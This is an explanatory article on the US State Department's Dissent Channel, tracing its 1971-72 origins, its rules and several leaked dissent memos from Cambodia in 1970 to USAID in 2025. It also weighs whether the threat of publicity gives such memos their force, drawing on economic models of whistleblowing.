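# Leaked government dissent memos and the threat of publicity as leverage

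## What a dissent cable is and why it was meant to stay secret

A dissent cable is a confidential message in which a US State Department employee objects to American foreign policy and asks the department's leaders to reconsider it. It goes through the Dissent Channel, a formal route that the department created in 1971 and 1972, in the last years of the Vietnam War. The department promises the author secrecy and a reply, but several of these messages have reached the press, some while the policy was still in dispute.

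That record leaves it unclear where a dissent cable's influence comes from, if it has any. Its argument might persuade the people who read it in private, or they might act on it because they expect an ignored memo to end up in a newspaper. The cable might also have no effect, and the channel might mainly give unhappy officials somewhere to put their objections. The answer also matters for AI companies, where employees can report safety concerns through confidential internal procedures.

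### The route of a cable

The rules are in chapter 2 FAM 070 of the Foreign Affairs Manual, the State Department's internal rulebook. The department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) lays out each step, and *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), from the Congressional Research Service, describes the same deadlines and duties. The department's *Post Organization* (2026), revised in April, still refers to the chapter, but details may have changed since 2017.

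The department's US citizen employees, at home or abroad, may send dissent cables, and so may those at the Agency for International Development, which runs foreign aid. Retirees, contractors and foreign nationals may not. Barring foreign nationals excludes many of the department's workers. The Congressional Research Service found that locally employed staff held 50,400 of its roughly 75,000 jobs in 2017, and most of them were presumably citizens of the host country.

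A dissent cable must address a substantive question of foreign policy. Reports of fraud, waste or lawbreaking go to the Inspector General, the department's internal investigator, and complaints about management go elsewhere. In the early years, officials used the dissent channel for all of these. Today they use it to argue that a lawful policy is a mistake, which affects their legal protection. They are expected to use it only after trying the ordinary channels or finding them blocked or too slow.

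An employee can send a dissent cable without anyone's clearance. The department encourages employees to show the text to a supervisor but does not require it. An ambassador who receives a dissent cable for transmission must send it promptly, even if the ambassador disagrees with it. The cable goes to the director of the Policy Planning Staff, the office that runs the channel. That office immediately gives copies to the Secretary of State, the Deputy Secretary, the Under Secretary for Political Affairs and the Executive Secretary. The chair of the Open Forum, an employee association that exists to bring alternative views into policy debates, also gets a copy. The director may show the cable to other senior officials, for example to get help with the reply, but should take the author's wishes into account.

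The director must acknowledge the message within two working days. A substantive reply, which the chair of the Open Forum must clear, should normally follow within 30 to 60 working days. The author can demand an answer, but the rules do not oblige anyone to change the policy or even to reconsider it at a meeting.

In practice, the department has fallen short of even that. In *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, the journalist Kai Bird (1984) reconstructed more than 20 early cables from dozens of interviews. In 1974 Thomas Boyatt, who directed the department's office for Cyprus, filed a dissent against Henry Kissinger's policy there. He lost the post within days and waited five months for a response that only acknowledged receipt. An officer in Poland who predicted martial law never got an answer, because it was imposed before the department replied. A Secretary of State on the distribution list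 may not read the cable. A working group within the Open Forum complained in 1984 that neither the Secretary nor the Under Secretary ever saw dissent messages, whereas Antony Blinken said in 2021 that he was reading and responding to every one. Much evidently depends on who holds the office. It is also unclear who now checks the replies, since the State Department (2025) marked the manual's section on the Open Forum as "currently under review" in April of that year.

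### What the department promises the author

Nobody may share the author's name or the contents of the cable with anyone outside the authorised list. The State Department says this is to protect the author from reprisal and because the messages are "a most sensitive element in the internal deliberative process". The second reason serves the institution and its leaders. An employee who breaks the rule risks a reprimand, suspension or dismissal and, in rare cases, criminal penalties. On its face, the rule covers a vindictive supervisor who gossips about a dissenter, and it also seems to cover dissenters who give their own cable to a reporter.

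The promise against retaliation is just as broad. Supervisors may not criticise an employee's use of the channel in a performance evaluation, or mark the employee down for the opinions in a cable. An employee who suspects retaliation can file a grievance, and the Inspector General can investigate and recommend discipline.

That promise did not protect Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Melbourne whose case Bird describes. The embassy disliked Purcell's reports on Australian trade unions and stopped forwarding them, so Purcell sent them through the Dissent Channel. Purcell then received the worst evaluation of a long list of past ratings, and a new ambassador asked Washington for Purcell's transfer. In November 1978 the Foreign Service Grievance Board found that the embassy had penalised Purcell for using the channel, and ordered the poor ratings removed from the file. Purcell had been retired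 for almost a year by then. The board declined to reprimand the two ambassadors involved because, it said, they were political appointees and had no performance folders in which to put a reprimand.

The writer of a dissent cable can't rely on either the department's own rules or whistleblower statutes for protection. The statutes do not always protect an employee who merely thinks a policy is wrong. According to *Stifling Dissent*, a report from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the federal office that handles whistleblower cases calls it "untested" whether the law would protect the use of a dissent channel.

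Going public is harder still. The State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026) requires employees who want to write or speak about current foreign policy, even as private citizens, to submit the text for review first. The department has up to 15 working days to review an ordinary article and can, in rare cases, forbid publication. Views sent through the Dissent Channel are exempt from this review.

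### The Cambodia letter

This arrangement grew out of a leaked protest letter. In the spring of 1970, President Nixon sent American troops into Cambodia, and a group of Foreign Service officers, the career diplomats who staff the department and its embassies, signed a letter of objection to Secretary of State William Rogers. Somebody leaked it while it was still circulating for more signatures. According to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, Nixon telephoned U. Alexis Johnson, one of the department's most senior officials, in the middle of the night and demanded that Johnson fire the signers at once. Johnson put Nixon off, and the signers kept their jobs, though they came under intense pressure to keep quiet.

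Accounts of the letter disagree about its date. Berndt, a historian at the department, and Holzer, a diplomat who once oversaw the channel, date it to November 1970. Bird puts it on the eve of the invasion, and The Foreign Service Journal (2011) ties it to Nixon's announcement in April. November cannot be right, because the protest was circulating by early May. On 11 May 1970 the FBI (1970) reported to Nixon that the veteran diplomat Averell Harriman had asked an ambassador, William Sullivan, whether he was among the 250 people at the State Department who had signed a protest. Harriman was expecting the signers at his house on 17 May.

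Sources disagree on the number of signers. The Foreign Service Journal gives 20 officers, Bird gives 50, Berndt and Holzer give more than 50, and the FBI gives 250. RallyPoint's *nixon defends invasion of cambodia*, a short history reposted on a discussion site, gives more than 250 and includes foreign aid employees. It is a weak source, but it suggests that the low figures may count Foreign Service officers at an early stage, while the high ones count everyone who had signed by the end. It is also possible that there were two letters, and none of these accounts settles the question.

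The letter leaked while a large internal reform of the department was still under way, so the leak could have shaped the result. That would have been unlikely if diplomats had written the letter in November 1970, when the reform was ending.

### From a reform report to a secret channel

William Macomber, the department's head of administration, had launched that reform in January 1970, months before the invasion. Documents in the State Department's official history, *Managing the Department of State*, show 13 task forces with about 20 members each. Their topics ranged from promotions and training to "stimulation of creativity" and "openness in the foreign affairs community". They had drafted 468 recommendations by July, and Macomber delivered the final set of about 500 to Rogers on 20 November. One recommendation was that officers be free to submit a dissenting statement. The Congressional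 Research Service traces the Dissent Channel to the task force on creativity.

The leak did not start the reform or the demand for a right to dissent. Thirty-nine Foreign Service officers died in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia between 1965 and 1975, and younger diplomats wanted a say in the policy that sent them there. They also had good reason to want protection, because objecting in writing was risky in the spring of 1970. On 14 May, three days after the FBI's letter, Nixon's chief of staff told Kissinger that the President wanted a list of "who our friends and opponents are in the Foreign Service". A memo from early April had already raised the idea of such a list, so the Cambodia letter did not prompt it.

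The department turned the recommendation into a rule on 23 February 1971. In a management bulletin, it told officers who could not agree with a report that they were "free to submit a dissenting statement without fear of pressure or penalty". The manual uses almost the same wording today. Berndt and Holzer point out that the bulletin did not contain the term "Dissent Channel" or any procedure. It did not specify who could dissent, to whom, or what would happen next. Within weeks, diplomats in Dacca, in what was then East Pakistan, used the new freedom to protest against American silence over mass killings by the Pakistani army.

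On 4 November 1971, the department cabled instructions to all posts, asking that every expression of dissent remain "at least in the first instance, in-house". Bird notes that The New York Times suggested later that month that the aim was to curb leaks. The chair of the Open Forum objected that the procedure required discretion from dissenters without obliging the department to do anything with what they wrote. The Open Forum asked for a designated office that would pass each dissent to a small group of senior officials and respond to its recommendations.

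It got most of this. On 8 April 1972 the department formally created the Dissent Channel and put the Policy Planning Staff in charge of it. Some accounts give 1971 as the founding year because they count from the bulletin. The result looks like a bargain in which officers accepted that their objections would stay inside the building, and the department accepted a duty to read and answer them. The phrase "at least in the first instance" did not specify what an officer might do if the department rejected an objection or never answered it.

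### How many cables there have been

Officials have rarely sent dissent cables. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files from 1972 to 2017, or almost nine a year. The department had about 25,000 Foreign Service and Civil Service employees in 2017. Low use does not show that diplomats agree with their leaders, because most disagreement at the department takes place in ordinary memos and meetings, and one cable can carry many signatures.

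Dissent messages peaked in 1977, at 33 by Berndt and Holzer's count and 28 by Bird's. Bird attributes the peak to the Carter administration, which encouraged dissent or at least attached no stigma to it. Purcell may also account for much of it, having filed as many as a dozen cables that year, which would be more than a third of the total on either count.

Bird's figure of 123 messages covers only 1971 to November 1984, though writers have sometimes cited it as the total for four decades. Bird found just five cables in 1983 and three in 1984 by the time of writing, and concluded that the channel was dying. Use later recovered, and if the two counts are comparable, officials sent around 280 more messages by 2017, or between eight and nine a year. People have continued to use the channel since then. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reported an award to ten people who had used it to defend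 their agency against decisions they thought endangered American foreign aid.

Outsiders can read only a fraction of the dissent cables and replies. In 2018 the department declassified many of the older ones in response to a freedom of information request, all from the 1980s or earlier. The rest of the retired files remain classified. For later decades, the only public evidence is what officials have chosen to describe and what someone has leaked.

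## Dissent memos that reached the press since 1993

Most of the leaks that people cite in arguments about dissent memos come from six disputes, five American and one British. Accounts of the oldest, over Bosnia, are the most confused because writers tend to treat two documents as one.

### Bosnia: a cable and a letter

In 1992 Serb forces besieged Sarajevo and drove Muslims from their homes across much of Bosnia, which had just broken away from Yugoslavia. President George H. W. Bush kept the United States out of the war. Bill Clinton campaigned on a tougher line but at first held back too. Documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that Vice President Al Gore objected in February 1993 to a European-backed peace plan that would have needed American troops, telling a White House meeting that "the American people will not want to send our boys there."

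Many of the State Department officials who followed the war day to day thought this policy was a disaster. In December 1992 three Foreign Service officers who had handled Yugoslav affairs for the previous two years sent a dissent cable urging the department to declare that Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, was committing genocide in Bosnia. Richard Johnson (1994), a State Department officer, mentions the cable in a footnote to *The Pin-Stripe Approach to Genocide* but does not say whether it leaked or received a reply. Also in December 1992, the acting Secretary of State, Lawrence Eagleburger, named senior Serb leaders as responsible for war crimes, and the United States voted for a UN resolution that described ethnic cleansing as a form of genocide. The department still did not make the declaration the three officers wanted. By the time Johnson wrote, its strongest statement was from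 November 1993, when it said that "certain acts" in the Serb campaign "constitute acts of genocide".

The leaked letter came four months after the cable. Marshall Harris, the Bosnia desk officer, decided to write directly to Clinton's Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, and eleven colleagues joined him. One of them, Janet Bogue (2025), recalls in an oral history that they did not use the Dissent Channel, which they associated with people posted overseas. They also wanted to bypass their superiors, who had been rewriting memos to play down the atrocities. The group included only people who worked on the war full time, and it did not seek out signatures. The letter contained no classified information, but they classified it to keep it private.

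The twelve asked for military action against the Serb forces, above all to break the sieges of Sarajevo and other cities. They finished the letter on a Friday afternoon, and one of Christopher's assistants ran down to the garage and handed it to him through the car window. Christopher met all twelve on the Monday and asked what the end game would be and how the United States would get out. Bogue found him sceptical but respectful. Afterwards the twelve agreed that Christopher had listened but that nothing would change.

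The New York Times had the letter by the end of that week. *U.S. Balkan Experts Urge Use of Force in Bosnia* (1993), the Roanoke Times' reprint of the New York Times story, quotes the signers as saying that existing policy had led to "Western capitulation to Serbian aggression". It also describes a separate memo to the White House in which Madeleine Albright, Clinton's ambassador to the United Nations, urged air strikes. Two internal appeals for force therefore became public on the same day.

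Christopher's side took it calmly. An unnamed senior official told the paper that the Secretary considered such meetings "a healthy part of the policy-making process", and when asked about reprisals, the department's spokesman flatly said no. But the signers' immediate bosses were angry and embarrassed, and the signers who worked in the Eastern Europe office soon had to find other jobs in the department. Bogue became a speechwriter for Christopher, and Harris resigned in August.

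The administration was already reconsidering its policy when the letter arrived. According to the Los Angeles Times' *State Dept. Aides Urge Use of Military Force in Bosnia*, it had begun a top-level review the week before the leak, and Christopher had told senators that the country was at a "hinge point" and must consider bombing Serb artillery. Clinton agreed in principle to air strikes at the start of May, but the administration then backed away. According to a list of official statements in TIME, Christopher said on 3 June that Bosnia "does not involve our vital interests", and on 21 July, with Sarajevo close to falling, that the United States was doing all it could.

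*Interview with Marshall Freeman Harris* (1998) describes the same months from the Bosnia desk. In May the United States and four other governments announced "safe areas" for civilians, but none of the five sent troops to protect them. Washington threatened air strikes in late July, but Harris concluded that their purpose was to push the Bosnian government into accepting partition. In the resignation letter to Christopher, quoted by The Independent, Harris wrote that the planned strikes were partly meant to "assuage our guilt". NATO first bombed Serb ground positions in April 1994. Its large bombing campaign came in late summer 1995, after the Srebrenica massacre, and the Dayton peace agreement followed that November.

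The Congressional Research Service gives a different account, naming "a leaked 1992 Bosnian Dissent Channel message" as the one message that did appear to affect policy and saying it has been credited as an impetus to Dayton. This description seems to combine the date and route of the December cable with the fame of the April letter. Alternatively, a different memo might have leaked as well, since the diplomat George Kenney (1998), who had resigned over Bosnia in August 1992, recalled about half a dozen dissent memos besides the letter. But the letter that made the news in April 1993, and that people remember, did not go through the Dissent Channel. If the Congressional Research Service did confuse it with the cable, its only example of a successful Dissent Channel message is mistaken.

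### Syria, June 2016

By 2016 the Syrian civil war had killed perhaps half a million people. President Obama had authorised strikes on the Islamic State but not on Bashar al-Assad's government. Fifty-one State Department officials, mostly mid-level and all involved in Syria policy, sent a dissent cable asking for "a judicious use of stand-off and air weapons". They wanted the United States to bomb Assad's forces, or at least credibly threaten to, so that Assad would keep to a ceasefire and negotiate.

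The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal both quoted the memo on 16 June. Accounts differ on whether it leaked before or after the signers filed it. Harry Kopp, a former diplomat who writes about the Foreign Service, says that it leaked in draft, before delivery. In *50 U.S. diplomats dissent of Obama's Syria policy in internal memo*, an Associated Press report from that week, Klapper (2016) cites officials who said that the signers had already transmitted the cable and that the department had since classified it. Kopp also dates the memo to July, a month after the newspapers quoted it, so the Associated Press is probably more reliable on the order of events. Both accounts may be partly right. The Nation's *The Diplomats' Revolt on Syria* notes that the version the Times posted online was a draft, which somebody could have leaked after the signers filed the final text.

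Secretary of State John Kerry had argued for years inside the administration for more military pressure on Assad, but Obama had refused. On 20 June Kerry told a reporter that the memo was "good", and the next day he met ten of the signers. The department's spokesman admitted that the current approach was "struggling" but would not say whether Kerry agreed with the signers. He said the Dissent Channel was confidential, although the memo's text had been on the internet for days.

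Kerry's warmth toward the memo made some people suspicious. In an opinion piece in Common Dreams (2016), the journalist Gareth Porter argued that senior officials had approved of the memo from the start. The dissent channel is supposed to be for views that cannot get through otherwise, and Porter reasoned that the signers had surely had many chances to make their case in ordinary meetings. The signers also wrote that they did not want a large-scale invasion. Nobody in the government was proposing one, so Porter concluded that they had written that sentence for the public. Porter's argument is all inference and cites no one who saw Kerry or Kerry's staff encourage the memo. An official quoted in The Wall Street Journal suggested instead that the signers may have been trying to influence the thinking of the next administration, which many people expected Hillary Clinton to lead.

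Obama did not change course and left office without ordering strikes on Assad. In April 2017, President Trump responded to a chemical attack by ordering the first deliberate American strike on Syrian government forces.

### The travel ban, January 2017

On 27 January 2017, a week after taking office, Trump signed an order that barred most citizens of seven mainly Muslim countries from entering the United States. Within days, diplomats began circulating a draft dissent message, arguing that the ban would not make the United States safer and would damage its relations with those seven countries. About 1,000 people reportedly signed it, roughly twenty times as many as had signed the message on Syria.

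The New York Times wrote that the draft travelled between embassies "like a chain letter — or a viral video". It published a version, without the names, before the organisers had delivered the memo. The Congressional Research Service calls the memo "crowdsourced" and notes that having so many participants made it hard to keep confidential.

The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, responded by asking whether "those career bureaucrats have a problem with it" and said that they "should either get with the program, or they can go". The promise in the State Department's manual that nobody would suffer for using the channel was still in force, but it did not bind Spicer, who worked for the White House.

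The administration did not withdraw the policy in response to the message. Federal courts blocked the order within days, Trump replaced it with a narrower one in March, and the Supreme Court upheld a third version in June 2018. The ban lasted until President Biden revoked it in January 2021.

### Gaza, autumn 2023

Several dissent memos about Gaza circulated at once, which makes any one of them harder to follow from start to finish. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and Israel began bombing Gaza the same day. Within weeks, staff at the State Department and the Agency for International Development (USAID) were drafting dissents.

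In early November 2023, Politico obtained a dissent memo that urged the United States to support a ceasefire in Gaza and to voice publicly the criticisms of Israeli tactics that it preferred to make in private. Politico could not establish how many people had signed the memo or whether they had filed it. About a week later, Axios reported on a five-page memo signed by 100 State Department and USAID employees. It also called for a ceasefire, and it accused President Biden of spreading misinformation about the war.

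In mid-November, Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, wrote to all staff, acknowledging that some of them disagreed with the policy and telling them that the department was listening. The administration kept supplying Israel with weapons. It pressed for pauses in the fighting to let in aid, and a week-long truce began on 24 November, but it still opposed a general ceasefire and on 8 December vetoed a UN Security Council resolution demanding one. In March 2024 it abstained on a similar resolution, allowing it to pass.

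### The end of USAID, March 2025

Trump froze almost all foreign aid on the first day of his second term, 20 January 2025, and his administration then began dismantling USAID. By early March it had put thousands of staff on leave and decided to cancel nearly 5,800 of the agency's 6,200 multi-year awards, worth $54 billion. It also put on leave a senior official who had written a series of memos warning that the freeze on life-saving aid endangered millions of lives.

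The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable* broke the news that more than 700 diplomats and civil servants had signed or anonymously supported a dissent cable to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They asked him to stop dismantling the agency, restore aid, halt the mass dismissals and respect federal employees' legal protections. The last request fits poorly with the rule that the dissent channel is for questions of foreign policy, though most of the cable was about American interests abroad.

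Somebody gave the cable to The Bulwark while the organisers were still gathering signatures. Reuters saw a copy at around the same time, but its report, published by Asharq Al-Awsat as *US Diplomats in Dissent Cable to Rubio Protest USAID Dismantling*, describes the cable as already filed. The organisers may have filed it in the hours between the two reports, or kept collecting names after filing it. The State Department did not immediately comment when Reuters asked.

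The cable's formal authors were the ten mid-level officers whose award was mentioned earlier. Several worked on contracts, at posts including Ukraine, Mexico and southern Africa. The American Foreign Service Association's award citation, *William R. Rivkin Award for Constructive Dissent by a Mid-Level Officer*, quotes one of the ten, Andrea Capellán, as saying that Secretary of State Rubio had publicly denied the cable's existence. Capellán's statement is the only evidence of the denial cited here. If it is accurate, Rubio went further than his predecessors in these cases, who admitted receiving something.

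AFSA also says that the cable increased scrutiny of the decisions and prompted inquiries from Congress. Another of the ten, Eric Burkett, was proud of having stood against the tide "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". The agency was dismantled anyway, and *Survey of foreign service officers reveals strain within State Department* (Kelemen, 2026), a radio report from December 2026, lists this as one of the reasons the department was in turmoil.

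### A British letter, May 2025

British Foreign Office staff have made the same kind of protest without a Dissent Channel. On 16 May 2025 more than 300 of them sent a letter to the Foreign Secretary, David Lammy, about the war in Gaza. They objected to continued arms sales and feared that Britain was becoming complicit in breaches of international law. Staff had raised similar concerns before.

The department's two most senior civil servants, Oliver Robbins and Nick Dyer, replied by pointing to the internal ways in which staff could raise concerns. They told anyone whose disagreement was profound that the "ultimate recourse is to resign from the Civil Service", and called this an honourable course. The BBC reported both the letter and the reply in June, after the exchange was complete, and the reply attracted at least as much attention as the letter.

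Robbins and Dyer were far politer than Spicer but gave much the same advice. That advice is fairly orthodox in Britain, where by tradition civil servants advise in private, ministers decide, and an official who cannot carry out the decision leaves. Britain had suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 arms export licences for Israel in September 2024, and it kept the rest, along with an exemption for parts of the F-35 fighter. It imposed sanctions on two Israeli ministers in June 2025 and recognised a Palestinian state that September.

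### How the texts got out

None of these accounts identifies a leaker, but they show who had the documents at the time, including people other than the signers.

Collecting signatures is the most obvious way for a memo to leak. The Cambodia letter of 1970, the travel-ban message and the USAID cable all leaked while organisers were collecting signatures. Everyone they approach has to read the memo before deciding whether to sign, so the people who refuse have seen it too. In 1970 organisers had to carry paper round an office, whereas in 2017 one person could send a draft to every embassy in an afternoon. Kopp concludes that a memo with 1,000 signers, or even 50, is "sure to leak".

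A memo with 1,000 signers will probably leak. It is harder to know whether one with 50 will, because lists of leaks omit the memos that stayed secret. Memos with even fewer signers can also leak. The Bosnia letter came from twelve people who wanted no publicity and had stopped others from joining, but it was in the newspaper a week after they finished it.

A draft is also easier to leak than a finished cable. The Policy Planning Staff can control who receives a cable only after the cable reaches it. Before that, the text is on its drafters' computers, often without a classification marking. The officials who described the Syria cable to the Associated Press said that it became classified after transmission, so leaking the final version would have been more serious than leaking an early draft. A leaked draft may not match what the leaders eventually received, and it usually comes without a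 reliable count of signers.

People who receive a dissent memo can also leak it. Eric Rubin (2013), another signer of the Bosnia letter, says it leaked after Christopher shared it with other government agencies. Because the letter was outside the Dissent Channel, the rules on who could see a dissent cable did not apply to it. Rubin remembers thirteen signers, while Bogue remembers twelve. Bogue does not know who leaked the letter, but doubts that any of the signers did, and does not have a copy of it. About a year after the leak, some of the signers each wrote down a guess over beers, and every guess was different.

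The newspaper's own account fits the idea that readers of the letter were involved in the leak. It attributes its description of the letter and of Albright's memo to officials "on both sides of the debate over using force", so opponents of intervention were also talking, and they had no reason to help the signers. In an interview later in 1993, Kenney said that State Department leaks normally came from political appointees on the seventh floor, where the Secretary has an office, but that career officials as senior as office directors had begun to talk quite openly to reporters about Bosnia.

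Dissent memos can also become public through members of Congress. The December 1992 cable became public because Congressman Frank McCloskey, who had been pressing Christopher to call the Serb campaign genocide, put Johnson's essay into the Congressional Record in February 1994. Harris, one of Johnson's main sources, was by then working for McCloskey as a foreign policy adviser. The essay revealed the cable's existence and what it requested, but not its text. Congress later pursued a 2021 cable from the embassy in Kabul much more forcefully.

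Finally, some officials disclose their dissent themselves, and those who have left the State Department have much less to lose by doing so. The Congressional Research Service names four officers who used the Dissent Channel to object to the Iraq war in 2003 and 2004. Three of them, Ann Wright, John Brady Kiesling and John Brown, resigned over the war in the spring of 2003.

The press has handled signers' names differently since Bosnia. In 1993 The New York Times identified signers, and Bogue came home to 56 answering machine messages. The newspapers that published the Syria and travel-ban texts left the signatures off, and The Bulwark did not know who had written or signed the USAID cable. Leaders could still have asked for the list of signers in each case, but signers no longer had to expect the press to name them.

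| Document | Request | Signers | How it reached the public | Leaders' response | Policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, dissent cable, December 1992 | Declare that Milosevic was committing genocide | 3 | Existence only, through the Congressional Record in 1994 | Unknown | No unequivocal finding by early 1994 |
| Bosnia, letter outside the channel, April 1993 | Military action against Serb forces | 12 (one signer says 13) | After delivery; The New York Times | Meeting before the leak; no formal reprisals | Air strikes agreed in principle, then dropped; first NATO bombing in April 1994, Dayton in 1995 |
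| Syria, dissent cable, June 2016 | Air strikes to make Assad negotiate | 51 | Draft text, apparently after filing; The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal | Kerry called it "good" and met ten signers | No strikes on Assad under Obama |
| Travel ban, dissent message, January 2017 | Opposed the ban | About 1,000 | Draft, before delivery; The New York Times | Spicer: "get with the program, or they can go" | Courts blocked the first order; a later version stood until 2021 |
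| Gaza, several memos, autumn 2023 | Ceasefire; public criticism of Israel | 100 on one memo, unknown on another | Politico and Axios; filing of the Politico memo unconfirmed | Blinken wrote to all staff | Arms supplies continued; veto in December 2023, abstention in March 2024 |
| USAID, dissent cable, March 2025 | Stop dismantling the agency and restore aid | Over 700 | During signature-gathering; The Bulwark, then Reuters | Rubio denied that it existed, according to one author | Agency dismantled |
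| Gaza, British staff letter, May 2025 | Objected to arms sales and possible complicity | Over 300 | After the reply; the BBC | Resignation described as the "ultimate recourse" | Most arms licences kept; sanctions on two ministers; recognition of Palestine |

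## The case that fear of exposure gives a dissent memo its force

One view is that a dissent memo has influence because it might leak. A Secretary of State can read a good argument, approve a polite reply and keep the policy unchanged. A newspaper story is harder to ignore, because reporters, members of Congress and foreign governments ask about it and somebody has to answer them. People who hold this view can still think the memo's argument has merit, but they think leaders will take it seriously only if ignoring it causes them trouble.

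Fred LaSor's recollections in *Dissent Channel message on Syria* fit the idea that leaders can safely ignore an argument made in private. LaSor, a retired diplomat, knew of only a handful of uses of the channel in 28 years and "never knew it to have influenced U.S. policy", but added that it might have. Diplomats would not normally hear about a secret cable that worked, so recollections like these are weak evidence.

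Soon after the Syria dissent memo leaked in 2016, Joseph Cassidy, a former diplomat who had worked on Syria at the National Security Council, wrote in Foreign Policy that "death by suffocation is unlikely to be the fate of the Syria memo," according to Business Insider's *The State Department's Syria revolt could have one important effect*. Cassidy cited the press attention after the leak and the unusual number of signers. Officials can suffocate a memo from three people by acknowledging it and then doing nothing, but that is harder when 51 colleagues and several newspapers are waiting to hear what happened.

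Publicity kept people talking about the Syria memo but did less to advance its argument. A month later, Cassidy (2016), in *Are Obama's Syria Dissenters Right?*, credited the signers with "prompting an overdue debate about our tactics". He admitted that most of the commentary, including his own, had been about procedure, such as whether the quarrel was inside the State Department or between the department and the White House. Few people had discussed whether the United States should go to war with Assad, and Cassidy thought the signers had proposed air strikes without a clear strategic goal. The White House told reporters that Obama had not read the memo. The signers were due a reply, but the department's spokesman said it would not be made public (VOA, 2016). Fred Hof, a former State Department adviser on Syria who sympathised with the signers, doubted that the memo would have any effect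 on Obama.

Cassidy was writing about a memo that had already leaked. The threat of exposure works earlier, while leaders can still hope to keep the memo out of the papers. Once it is published, they can no longer keep it secret by agreeing to it. They might still give way to end the bad coverage, but that pressure is different from the threat of exposure.

### Complaints with a threat behind them

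The general idea is older than the Dissent Channel. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when a firm or organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Managers listen more closely to complaints from people who could leave. But exit can also weaken voice, since the people who care most may be the first to go. Hirschman thought that officials who ran public schools might even welcome the departure of the most demanding parents to private schools. He did not set out his argument mathematically, but others have since done so. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017), for example, aims to capture the common elements of most political situations in a single model.

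The obvious exit for a diplomat is resignation, which leaders may not mind much. The heads of the British Foreign Office recommended it to their own staff in 2025. A large department can replace most of the people who resign, and their departure removes critics. A leak is more awkward for leaders because it makes the dispute public while the leaker stays in the department, usually unidentified and able to leak again. On this view, the possibility of a leak strengthens a dissent memo in the same way that the possibility of customers taking their business elsewhere strengthens their complaints.

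Michael Ting's *Whistleblowing* (2008) formally models a similar situation. An employee's effort determines the quality of a project, and a manager decides whether to approve the project and whether to discipline the employee. The employee and a politician outside the agency both want only good projects approved, but the politician can learn the project's quality only if the employee goes over the manager's head. The politician can then override the manager.

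Ting found that protecting whistleblowers does not always help the politician. If the manager tends to reject projects, protection only helps, because it stops the manager from suppressing the employee's effort. If the manager tends to approve them, protection can make employees harder to motivate, and the lost effort may outweigh the value of the information. The politician may then do best to ban whistleblowing.

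Disclosure works in Ting's model because someone above the manager shares the employee's goal and can reverse the decision. Dissenting diplomats seldom have such an ally, because the person at the top is the president, who often chose the policy they object to. A sympathetic senator or newspaper can embarrass the president but normally cannot overrule a foreign policy decision. Diplomats also more often dispute a judgement than reveal a hidden fact. The model therefore supports the claim that an outside audience can change a manager's behaviour, but it probably overstates how much a leaked dissent memo can do.

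A second model, from *Public Disclosure, Private Revelation or Silence* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2008), is closer to the position of someone writing a dissent memo. An employee who has seen a violation can say nothing, tell the manager privately or go public, and the manager sets the penalties for each in advance. Neither knows how much the other cares about the public good relative to personal gain, so the penalties also help the employee judge whether the manager would fix a problem reported in private. An employee who expects a fix has less reason to go public. Leaders who understand this have a reason to act on what they hear in private, because doing so can make a leak less likely.

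### The Dacca telegram

The best evidence that leaders fear a leak comes from April 1971, before the Dissent Channel had a name. Archer Blood was the American consul general in Dacca, now Dhaka, the main city of East Pakistan. About a thousand miles of Indian territory separated East Pakistan from West Pakistan, which dominated the government and the army. In December 1970 the Awami League, a party that wanted self-rule for the east, won almost every seat there, which gave it a majority in the national assembly. Pakistan's military ruler, Yahya Khan, postponed the assembly, and on the night of 25 March 1971 he sent the army against the League and its supporters. Blood estimated that 4,000 to 6,000 people died in the Dacca area over the next several days.

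Officials in Washington had already heard the case against a crackdown. Nearly three weeks before, U. Alexis Johnson, the official Nixon had telephoned about the Cambodia letter, told a White House meeting that force would end in "a blood-bath with no hope of West Pakistan reestablishing control". The State Department's *South Asia Crisis, 1971* (2005), a volume of the official documentary history of American foreign policy, prints the minutes. Johnson's warning made little difference. On 26 March Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, asked a meeting whether everyone agreed that there was nothing to do except evacuate Americans if necessary, and everyone who answered agreed. CBGR1971's *WSAG Meeting Minutes* (2026) reproduces the minutes of that meeting, where Kissinger also summarized Nixon's view as "He doesn't want to do anything." Nixon did not want anyone to accuse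 him of encouraging Pakistan to break up.

On 6 April, six weeks after the management bulletin promised officers freedom to dissent, twenty American officials in Dacca signed a telegram of protest. The text is in the State Department's *Telegram From the Consulate General in Dacca to the Department of State*. They began by citing the reform task forces' proposals on "openness", then accused their government of failing to denounce atrocities and of showing "what many will consider moral bankruptcy". They wrote that the word genocide applied. They were particularly annoyed that the Soviet Union had publicly defended democracy in Pakistan when the United States had not.

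Blood thought it improper for the head of the post to sign, so he added a note of support instead. He also argued that backing "the likely loser" was foolish from the standpoint of American interests. He thought the Bengalis, the people of East Pakistan, would probably win and set up an independent Bangladesh, which they did that December.

Some accounts give a larger number of signers. ADST's *Our Government Has Evidenced Moral Bankruptcy* (2014), which prints excerpts from a 1989 interview with Blood, gives 29. That figure probably includes the nine officials in Washington who wrote to Secretary of State William Rogers on the same day to support the telegram.

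The telegram arrived in Washington marked Confidential, the lowest of the three main classification levels, with no special limit on distribution. Somebody at the State Department then added the marking "Limdis", for limited distribution. Kissinger suggested in his memoirs that the consulate had chosen a low classification on purpose, so that many people in Washington would see the message. Blood denied this. In the interview he said he had used the highest classification his post normally used, which he remembered as Secret with limited distribution. The document contradicts him on both counts. But Blood was recalling, 18 years later, a marking chosen during a massacre and an evacuation, and officials in Washington could not have told from the marking whether the choice was careless or deliberate.

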